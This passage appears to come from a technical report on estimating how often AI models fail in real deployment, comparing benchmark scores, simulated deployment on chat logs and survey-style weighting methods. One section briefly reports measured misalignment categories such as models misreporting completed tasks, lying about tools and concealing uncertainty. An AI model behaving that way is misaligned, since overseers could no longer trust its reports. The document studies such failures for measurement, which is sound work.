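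The p-value for the prediction about Challenging Prompts fell just below 0.05 only after the team had seen the outcomes and corrected a mistake that had made the estimates for those prompts look worse. Williams and colleagues therefore say the result should not be called confirmatory. The forecasts made before release, which are the ones a developer would have had when deciding whether to release, passed neither test.

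They also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 3 of every 100,000 conversations, and an audit of production traffic found none. That conclusion assumes the audit would have caught anything that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations.

### Challenging Prompts and production rates

Challenging Prompts are the closest thing to an ordinary safety benchmark with production rates published beside it. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the prompts about graphic violence, while only 13.7 of every 100,000 production responses contained a failure of that kind. The test failure rate is about 1,200 times the production rate. For sexual content, the ratio is about 61 (6.7% against 110.2 per 100,000).

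Much of this gap must come from topic, because each test score covers only prompts about one harm and the production rate covers all traffic. Calibrating on topic would multiply each score by that topic's share of traffic. Williams and colleagues don't give those shares, but dividing the production rate by the test score gives the share that would have made the topic-calibrated score exactly right. If premise 1 held and users' requests stayed much the same, this share would be similar for every model.

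| Harm category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.13% | 0.08% | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.29% | 0.30% | 2.3 |
| Sexual content | 1.3% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 2.8 |
| Self-harm | 0.11% | 0.08% | 0.11% | 0.28% | 3.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 4.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.27% | 0.11% | 0.80% | 0.36% | 7.4 |
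| Hate | 0.10% | 0.24% | 0.85% | 0.68% | 8.7 |

(The other two categories, extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, had a test score of zero for at least one model.)

Topic calibration would have worked fairly well for violence, where a single share fits all four models. For hate, the test score fell from 11.7% for GPT-5 to 2.1% for GPT-5.2, while the production rate rose from 11.4 to 17.8 per 100,000. A share that was right for GPT-5 would therefore have made the estimate for GPT-5.2 almost nine times too low. Hateful requests seem unlikely to have become nine times as common within a few months. The change of model evidently affected results on the test prompts and in ordinary conversations differently, as it would if the two differed in some feature other than topic.

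Some of the variation is probably noise. OpenAI's test sets may be small, so a score of 0.9% could reflect only one or two failures. Changes in traffic would add more variation. Another possible cause is that fixing known failures can lower a developer's score on those prompts without much reducing failures in the rest of its traffic.

We can attempt a topic-only calibration for GPT-5.4 by multiplying its Challenging Prompts scores by the WildChat shares that Yu and colleagues used. This gives 397 failures per 100,000 for sexual content (the production rate was 110.2), 8.0 for hate (39.0) and 0.65 for self-harm (3.7). The estimate for sexual content is too high by a factor of 3.6, and those for hate and self-harm are too low by factors of 4.9 and 5.7. Deployment simulation was within a factor of 1.6 of the production rate in all three categories. The comparison is rough because WildChat is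 old and the two sources may define their categories differently, so we can't tell how much of the error comes from premise 1 and how much from the traffic totals.

For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a line to predict production rates from test scores, using only three points, one for each earlier model. For sexual content, the earlier models with higher test scores had lower production rates, so the line sloped downward. GPT-5.4's test score rose, so the line predicted a fall in its production rate from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 110.2. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the test, and the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. These two categories and extremism account for nearly all of the simulation's average advantage over the lines. The lines did better than the simulation on harassment, self-harm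 and violence.

Scores on Challenging Prompts were also weak predictors of whether the production rate would rise or fall from one model to the next. They predicted the direction correctly for 16 of 27 changes, compared with 20 for deployment simulation. Among the 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold, they were right about 7 and deployment simulation about 12. A tester who used a hard set of prompts only to compare two models would therefore often have been wrong about which had the lower production rate, even within a single topic.

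### WildChat as a substitute for recent traffic

Outside testers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the simulation on 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, without weighting them. Averaged over GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the mean error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent production conversations. The WildChat simulation also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time; guessing would be right 50% of the time.

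A 2.44-fold error is small compared with the gap between a typical benchmark and real traffic. Nobody selected the WildChat conversations for difficulty, which probably matters more than their age. The small error is encouraging for outside testers, although the test covers only OpenAI's models, and WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report a separate analysis covering five models and 19 categories, so its figures differ from those in the paper. The correlation between WildChat and production rates was 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11. When they ranked the five models within each category by WildChat rate and by production rate, the average rank correlation was 0.57, so WildChat rates reflect differences between models as well as between categories.

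The largest errors were in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with work as an agent, such as misreporting completed tasks and lying about tools. They describe the errors there as about 37 times larger than in the other categories. That figure is hard to interpret because they also give a mean error of 3.6-fold for all eight misalignment categories, including these six, so the two averages can't have used the same method. Larger errors in the agent-related categories are still plausible, because the sample contained few tool-heavy sessions. About 67% of the sampled conversations had two user messages or fewer, and 3% consisted of only a greeting.

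Hiding the model's private reasoning from the grader, to match what outside testers can see, raised the mean error for misalignment categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in the paper, though the difference was not statistically significant. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger set of models, the mean error rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The largest increase in that set was for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

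### Calibration on several features

None of these comparisons tests calibration on several prompt features, and there appears to be no published study that calibrates a safety benchmark this way and checks the result against production.

A few studies come close. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) derives a benchmark score weighted to a deployment's mix of prompts, and the weighting could cover several features at once. The derivation assumes that a model performs equally well on benchmark and deployment prompts with the same features, so it doesn't test premise 1. The paper's experiments, on eight benchmarks such as MATH-500 and TruthfulQA, measure accuracy within subgroups but don't test the deployment-weighted score.

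Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, correct for differences in both the people who rate responses and the content they rate. Their estimator combines reweighting with a model that predicts human ratings, and it gives a valid answer if either part is good enough. This protects against a badly fitted model, but both parts use only the recorded features. Guerdan and colleagues assume these features are rich enough that ratings follow the same pattern in both settings. They tested the method on sampling bias they had created themselves.

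For *HUMAINE*, Prolific asked more than 20,000 participants in the United States and Britain to compare 27 models, then weighted their judgements by age, ethnicity and political affiliation to match census data. This corrects for the demographic mix of the judges, but the study measures preferences and has no failure rate to compare with real traffic.

WildChat would allow a direct test of calibration, with its conversations serving as the traffic. A tester would draw 100,000 of them at random, have one model write the next response in each, and grade the responses. This would give a target failure rate with little sampling noise. The tester would then run the same model and grader on a safety benchmark, and label topic, language, conversation length and adversarial wording in both sets. They would calibrate the benchmark score first on topic alone, then on more features, and finally on combinations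 of them, and compare each calibrated score with the target.

This design would isolate premise 1. The model, environment and grader would be identical, and the tester could count the traffic totals instead of estimating them and see any missing groups. Because WildChat is public, the tester could also check the classifier's labels by hand. Any remaining gap larger than sampling noise would have to come from unmatched features. Repeating the test with several models and benchmarks would show how often adding a feature makes the estimate worse.

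The main difficulty is that failures are rare. Suppose calibration left an effective sample of 500 benchmark prompts. At a failure rate of 0.3%, the tester would expect one or two failures, far too few to detect a twofold bias. At 5%, the 95% confidence interval would be about plus or minus two percentage points, which is narrow enough to detect one. The test would therefore need a model that fails fairly often.

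*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) suggests a candidate for the test. Two small models answered each of 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts five times. Qwen 2.5 7B failed at least once on 771 prompts, and Gemma 3n E4B on 84. With 150 responses per prompt, the number of prompts on which Qwen failed at least once rose to 1,554, but its average failure rate barely changed. Extra responses to the same prompts would therefore add little to the test, which needs more prompts of the kinds that get large weights.

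The result would apply to ordinary chat from 2023 and 2024. It would be less informative about determined attackers because, according to Kaur, no large public collection of real adversarial traffic exists. WildChat's 9,845 jailbreak queries provide some data, but they follow well-known templates.

As a further test, OpenAI could use data it already has to weight the WildChat conversations to match recent production traffic on topic, language and length. If those features explain why WildChat gives larger errors than recent conversations, the mean error should fall from 2.44-fold towards 1.75-fold. If it stays near 2.44-fold, the important differences between the old and new conversations would be in other features.

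## How to detect and bound the remaining bias

A tester who has no production failure rates can still detect some errors from traffic totals alone and bound others by making assumptions about a missing feature. Measuring the remaining bias requires graded responses to real traffic.

### Checks that need only traffic totals

The cheapest check is to leave a feature out of the calibration even though its traffic total is available, and see whether the weighted benchmark reproduces that total anyway. In the worked example, the topic-only weights count each sensitive prompt 0.0625 times and each ordinary prompt 4.75 times. Sensitive adversarial prompts make up 60% of the benchmark and ordinary adversarial ones 10%, so the weighted share of adversarial prompts is

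$$0.60 \times 0.0625 + 0.10 \times 4.75 = 51\% .$$

The traffic figure is 1.45%, and sampling noise could explain only six or seven percentage points of the difference. Weights that match wording alone fail the same check on topic, because they imply that 67% of prompts are sensitive, compared with only 5% of traffic.

The benchmark results then show whether the mismatched feature also changes the failure rate. Adversarial wording raises the rate in both topics, so the calibration should include wording.

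If topic weights leave wording as far off as this check found, they have probably not corrected features with no traffic total either, such as the user's intent or persistence, because test designers tend to choose prompts for those too. Passing the check is less informative, since a weighted benchmark can have the right share of coding requests and still have far too many manipulative ones. Separate totals can also match traffic when combinations don't, as happened with raking on topic and wording, and only a traffic total for the combination would detect that error.

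The check can also raise false alarms. *Estimation of response propensities and indicators of representative response using population-level information* compares survey respondents with population tables. It warns that inaccurate population figures lead to wrong conclusions about how representative a sample is, and that the survey and the table must define each variable in the same way. For prompts, using different classifiers on the benchmark and the traffic could create an apparent mismatch.

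A tester can also compare scores under different sets of calibration variables. In the worked example, the scores ranged from 12.81% with nothing matched to 0.279% after raking to both totals. At most one of these scores can be right, so the difference between them is strong evidence that the choice of features matters.

Agreement between calibrations is much weaker evidence. In the earlier example with language, calibrating on topic alone gave 2.72% and raking on topic and language gave 2.73%. Neither calibration matched wording, so an excess of adversarial prompts could have pushed both scores up by about the same amount. Adding a feature that overlaps with those already matched, or that has little to do with failures, will barely move the score whether or not it is right.

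### Trying a range of totals

Often the tester can label a feature in the benchmark but doesn't know how common it is in traffic. Hartman and Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, suggest repeating the calibration with a range of assumed values for that frequency. They tried this with political interest in a Michigan poll from October 2020. People who are interested in politics answer polls more readily, but there is no good figure for how common that interest is in the population. Joe Biden's estimated lead barely moved as the assumed share of very interested voters went from 0% to 100%, so leaving political interest out of the weights had caused little bias.

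In the worked example the result is quite different. Suppose the tester has labelled the wording of every benchmark prompt, and rakes on topic and an assumed share of adversarial prompts:

| Assumed adversarial share of traffic | Calibrated score |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.22% |
| 1.45% (the true share) | 0.28% |
| 5% | 0.48% |
| 10% | 0.75% |
| 20% | 1.26% |
| 51% (implied by the topic-only weights) | 2.72% |

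The tester can bound the score without knowing the exact share of adversarial traffic. If she is confident that the share is below a tenth, the score should be below 0.75%, so 2.72% is far too high. This bound assumes that no other important feature is missing and that raking gets the combinations roughly right.

### Sensitivity analysis for a feature nobody labelled

For features that nobody has recorded, Hartman and Huang derive a formula for the bias. Write $w$ for the weights the tester used, scaled to average 1, and $w^*$ for the ideal weights, which would also match the missing feature. The error in the weights is $\varepsilon = w - w^*$. Then

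$$\text{bias} = \rho_{\varepsilon,Y}\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(Y)\,\operatorname{var}(w)\,\frac{R^2_\varepsilon}{1-R^2_\varepsilon}} .$$

The tester can compute $\operatorname{var}(Y)$, the variance of the outcome in the sample, and $\operatorname{var}(w)$ from the data, but has to assume the other two quantities. $R^2_\varepsilon$ is the share of the variance of the ideal weights that comes from the error, and it is zero if the weights have balanced the missing feature. $\rho_{\varepsilon,Y}$ is the correlation between the error and the outcome, and it is positive if prompts with too much weight tend to cause more failures.

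We can check the formula on the worked example, where the ideal weights are known. Topic-only calibration gives $\operatorname{var}(Y) = 0.112$, $\operatorname{var}(w) = 3.5$, $R^2_\varepsilon = 0.55$ and $\rho_{\varepsilon,Y} = 0.034$, and the formula returns the bias of 2.40 percentage points. This bias makes up almost nine tenths of the score, even though the correlation is only 0.034.

Hartman and Huang also condense the analysis into a "robustness value". If $b$ is a threshold that would change the tester's conclusion and $\hat\mu$ is her estimate, the value is

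$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{a^2+4a}-a\right), \qquad a = \frac{(\hat\mu-b)^2}{\operatorname{var}(Y)\operatorname{var}(w)} .$$

The robustness value is the share of the variation in both the ideal weights and the outcome that the error would have to explain to move the estimate to the threshold. It was 11% for Biden's 4.6-point lead in the Michigan poll but only 1% for Donald Trump's 0.4-point lead in a North Carolina poll. Both candidates won those states, so a low robustness value does not mean the conclusion is wrong.

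Suppose a developer will release a model only if its failure rate in deployment is below 1%. For the topic-only score of 2.72%, the robustness value is 2.7%. Omitting wording explained 55% of the variation in the ideal weights but only 0.1% of the variation in failures, so a tester who asked whether any omitted feature could explain 2.7% of both would have missed the effect of wording. Hartman and Huang also recommend plotting the bias for every combination of the two unknowns.

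The analyst can use the observed features to judge how strong a missing feature could plausibly be. The analyst drops one observed feature from the calibration, measures how the weights change, and calculates the bias that a missing feature of the same strength would cause. In Michigan, a missing feature as strong as party identification would have biased Biden's lead by 1.9 points. To erase the lead, it would have had to be 2.4 times as strong as party identification and work in the opposite direction. In North Carolina, a missing feature less than a third as strong as party identification would have been enough to erase the lead.

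In the worked example, the strength of a missing feature is measured against topic, which moved the score by 10.1 points. A missing feature only 17% as strong as topic could bring the deployment rate down to 1%. Wording is 24% as strong by this measure, and few testers could be confident that they hadn't left out a feature that strong.

The analysis shows that the deployment rate is above 1% unless a missing feature is at least 17% as strong as topic, but it doesn't estimate the probability that such a feature exists. Hartman and Huang set no cutoffs for a "robust" result, and they warn that comparisons with observed variables can mislead if none of those variables predicts the outcome or selection well. A benchmark could therefore look robust only because its labeled features are weak.

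### Selection-bias indices

Little, West, Boonstra and Hu proposed an index with a single unknown, which Andridge and West (2022), in *New Measures for Assessing Non-Ignorable Selection Bias in Non-Probability Samples*, explain. The analyst first combines the calibration variables into one predictor $X$ of the outcome $Y$. For a benchmark, this could be the failure rate expected from a prompt's topic. The estimated bias of the raw average is then

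$$\frac{\phi + (1-\phi)\,r}{\phi\, r + (1-\phi)}\cdot\frac{s_Y}{s_X}\left(\bar{x}-\bar{X}\right).$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\bar X$ are the averages of the predictor in the sample and the population, $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are standard deviations in the sample, and $r$ is the sample correlation between $X$ and $Y$. The unknown $\phi$ ranges from 0 to 1. When $\phi = 0$, selection depends on the predictor but not on the outcome itself, and the formula gives the same correction as regression calibration. When $\phi = 1$, selection depends on the outcome instead, and the estimated bias is $1/r^2$ times as large. To make these assumptions easier to judge, *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model* (2024) expresses the same model in terms of how the outcome affects the chance of selection.

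The data contain no information about $\phi$, so analysts report the index at 0, 0.5 and 1. Boonstra, Little and colleagues (2021) found in simulations that the index tracked the true bias better than other diagnostics, even when the assumed $\phi$ was wrong. Andridge and West describe a test that treated smartphone users as a sample from a large US family survey. The index's range from $\phi = 0$ to $\phi = 1$ contained the true bias in 9 of 12 cases where $r$ was above 0.4, but in only 5 of 16 where $r$ was lower. A version of the index for proportions moved the Household Pulse estimates of vaccination in the right direction, though with wide intervals.

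Hammon and Zinn (2025), in *Validating an Index of Selection Bias for Proportions in Non-Probability Samples*, treated 10,963 respondents to a German survey as the population and the 3,381 who used the internet and were interested in politics as the sample. The index's range contained the true bias for eight of ten outcomes. The exceptions were being Catholic and having children, although the predictor for having children was one of the strongest. The average of that predictor was almost the same inside and outside the sample, so the index showed the sample estimate as 0.3 to 1.0 points too high, when it was actually 1.2 points too low.

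In both cases, the predictor and the outcome had opposite effects on selection, which the index assumes cannot happen. A benchmark with too few long conversations and too many adversarial prompts can have the same structure. In the earlier example where the two errors cancelled, an index based on length would have implied that the raw score was too low at every value of $\phi$, even though the score was exactly right.

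The index is also less useful when failures are rare, because benchmark features usually predict single failures poorly. In the worked example, $r$ is 0.16, and at $\phi = 0.5$ the index gives a bias of 63 percentage points for a raw score of 12.81%. The version of the index for proportions avoids impossible rates, but it still assumes that the predictor is roughly normally distributed, which a two-valued topic label is not. For most benchmarks, trying a range of totals for a plausible missing feature will be more useful.

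### A small random sample of graded traffic

A tester with access to real traffic can estimate the deployment failure rate directly by running a small deployment simulation. She draws 1,000 prompts at random, runs the new model on them and grades the responses. She should expect about three failures if the deployment rate is 0.322% and about 27 if it is 2.72%. A cutoff at ten failures would pick the wrong one of these two rates less than once in a thousand tries.

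A sample this small can reveal a large bias, but it measures the failure rate imprecisely. Three failures in 1,000 prompts give a 95% confidence interval of 0.06% to 0.87%, which rules out the topic-only score but leaves a wide range of possible rates. Distinguishing the true rate from the raked score of 0.279% would take roughly 70,000 prompts.

The failure rate in the random sample is already unbiased, so the benchmark is worth keeping only if it adds precision. The difference estimator is a standard way to combine the two. It starts from a predicted chance of failure $m_i$ for every prompt in traffic and corrects the average prediction by the average error in the graded sample:

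$$\hat F = \bar m_{\text{traffic}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - m_i\right).$$

If the predictions are the benchmark's failure rate for each topic, the first term is the calibrated score, 2.72%. The second term averages −2.40 points, which cancels the remaining bias. This works no matter how bad the predictions are, because the random sample measures their average error.

Bad predictions do reduce precision, however. With 1,000 graded prompts, the combined estimate has a standard error of 0.19 percentage points, compared with 0.18 for the random sample alone. Scaling the predictions to about a quarter of their size would make the combined estimate more precise than the random sample alone, but only by about 1%. Once the tester has a random sample, this benchmark's topic rates add almost nothing to the estimate of the deployment rate.

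Prediction-powered inference uses the same formula to correct an automated grader. The grader's verdicts take the place of the predictions, and people label a random subset of the responses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the corrected estimate is unbiased for samples of any size. In large samples it also has a smaller variance than the correction based on estimated hit and false-alarm rates, which was used earlier for the wording classifier. The method corrects the grading but not the mix of prompts, so if all the responses come from a benchmark, it estimates the benchmark's failure rate by human standards, not the failure rate in deployment.

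The rarity of failures limits the gain here too. The grader in the earlier example catches every failure but also flags 1% of safe responses, and the true failure rate is 0.3%. If it grades 100,000 responses and people check 2,000 of them, prediction-powered inference removes the bias but has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.12 for the 2,000 human labels alone. The standard error is larger because the false alarms outnumber the real failures and add noise. A tuned version, which gives the grader's verdicts less weight, lowers the standard error to 0.11. Chen and colleagues show that for yes-or-no outcomes this version is as precise as any such method can be in large samples.

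Doubly robust estimation has a similar formula but doesn't require graded traffic. It takes the prediction errors from the benchmark and weights them:

$$\hat F = \bar m_{\text{traffic}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k \in \text{benchmark}} w_k\left(y_k - m_k\right).$$

As with Guerdan and colleagues' method, the estimate is right if either the weights or the predictions are right, but a feature missing from both still biases it. If the weights and predictions both use only topic, the prediction errors average zero within each benchmark topic, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 2.72%. Hartman and Huang's sensitivity analysis also applies to this estimator, with the prediction errors in place of the outcomes.

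The difference estimator avoids this problem only because its graded sample is random. Suppose reviewers picked adversarial conversations ten times as often as others, and the tester treated the result as a random sample. The correction would average −1.80 points instead of −2.40, and the estimate would be 0.93%, nearly three times the true rate. Treating conversations that users reported or a filter caught as a random sample would cause the same kind of error. Chen and colleagues likewise assume that the choice of responses for human labelling is unrelated to either the grader's verdict or the human's.

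### Sampling likely failures with known chances

A tester can oversample likely failures without causing bias if she sets the chances herself and records them. Pinterest does this to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe. A model gives each item a risk score $s_j$. If the item had $C_j$ views that day, its chance $p_j$ of being picked on each draw is proportional to

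$$C_j\,(s_j + \epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that leaves every item some chance of selection. A language model labels the sampled items, with $Y_j = 1$ for a violation, and the estimated share of views that went to violating content is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j / p_j}{\sum_j C_j / p_j} .$$

An item with ten times the usual chance of selection gets a tenth of the usual weight. The risk score affects only how often the system samples an item, not whether the item counts as a violation, so a poor score makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

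Each of these weights is one divided by the item's known chance of being sampled, so the weighted sample counts every item once on average, whatever its features, including those nobody has thought of. Calibrated weights guarantee only that the sample matches the totals the tester chose.

Weighting by estimated chances of selection can remove most of the bias when the data are rich. *Quantifying and adjusting for selection biases* used registers covering 296,987 Norwegian mothers to estimate each mother's chance of joining a long-running study. Weighting by these estimates reduced the bias in average values by 93% and in associations between variables by 75%. Such registers are rare, and benchmark developers usually have nothing like them for the prompts they didn't choose.

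Risk-based sampling adds more precision when the scores predict failures better. If a tester could sort the worked example's traffic perfectly into its four kinds, the best allocation would sample sensitive adversarial prompts at about ten times their share of traffic. Her 1,000 graded prompts would then be as informative as about 2,000 randomly sampled ones. The gain is limited because 29% of failures come from plain ordinary prompts, where nothing predicts which response will fail.

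The labels also need checking. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all detections are false. They estimate the labeller's error rates on items drawn by the same random design, since a convenience sample could give misleading rates. Their system has run daily for over a year, but Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with other figures.

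Pinterest also uses a form of calibration where direct sampling would cost too much. In *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) group content by model score and use the random samples to estimate once how common a category is in each group. They then apply these rates to about 100 experiments a day. This relies on a version of premise 1, that items with similar scores are equally likely to belong to the category in every experiment.

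In about 300 audits against direct samples, the method's 95% interval contained the direct estimate 92% of the time. It did less well in one experiment that filtered out high-scoring content. The direct estimates fell by 0.70 percentage points in one category and 0.31 in another, while the calibrated estimates fell by 1.03 and 0.49. Noise could explain much of either gap, but the assumption is also least safe when a filter changes which items remain. Pinterest can detect such errors because it keeps drawing random samples, but a tester with only a calibrated benchmark cannot.

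### Failures too rare to sample

If a random sample of $n$ conversations contains no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. For 1.3 million conversations, that limit is about 2.3 per million. Almost no random sample is large enough to detect a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, unless the tester can make the failure more likely and correct the estimate for that change.

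Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this for a model's responses to a given prompt. They alter the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, draw responses from that version, and weight each response by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it. For a prompt $c$ and $k$ sampled responses $x_i$, the estimated chance of a harmful response is

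$$\hat Q(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities under the original and the unsafe model, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. As at Pinterest, the weights are known, because both models assign an exact probability to every response. The method matched ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and it could estimate chances of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses.

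Small chances of a harmful answer are common. When Angell and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response to each of 313 harmful requests, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

These rates are for individual prompts, so a deployment rate requires averaging them over traffic. Combining the method with a random sample of prompts could make the estimate much more precise. In the worked example, the standard error would fall from 0.18 to 0.05 percentage points if the tester knew the exact chance of failure on each of 1,000 random prompts. That assumes all prompts of one kind have the same chance of failure. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change that chance by orders of magnitude, so a few unusual prompts may account for most of the risk, and a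 random sample could miss them.

Whether the method can find a one-in-10-million failure depends on why the failure is rare. If common prompts each have a tiny chance of causing it, sampling from an unsafe version of the model may reveal it. If the failure happens reliably but only on a kind of prompt that almost nobody sends, the tester needs to find that kind of prompt first and then estimate how common it is in traffic.

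### What outside evaluators can do without the logs

Most of these methods need data that only the developer has, but an outside evaluator can sometimes apply them without seeing any conversations. The left-out-feature check requires one more traffic total from the developer. For the random-sample check, the developer could run the evaluator's grader on its own traffic and release only the number of responses graded and the number of failures.

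Privacy rules can prevent even that. Three failures may be too few to publish under rules that withhold small groups, like those Anthropic applies to rare topics. The evaluator also can't read the flagged conversations to check for false alarms, which may make up half or more of them when failure rates are low. Angell and colleagues' method needs access to a model's internal activity and its probabilities, which outsiders usually have only for models with public weights.

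The evaluator also has to trust that the sample was random. Choosing the random seed herself would keep the developer from picking favourable conversations, but the developer could still leave temporary chats, business accounts or banned users out of the log before the draw.
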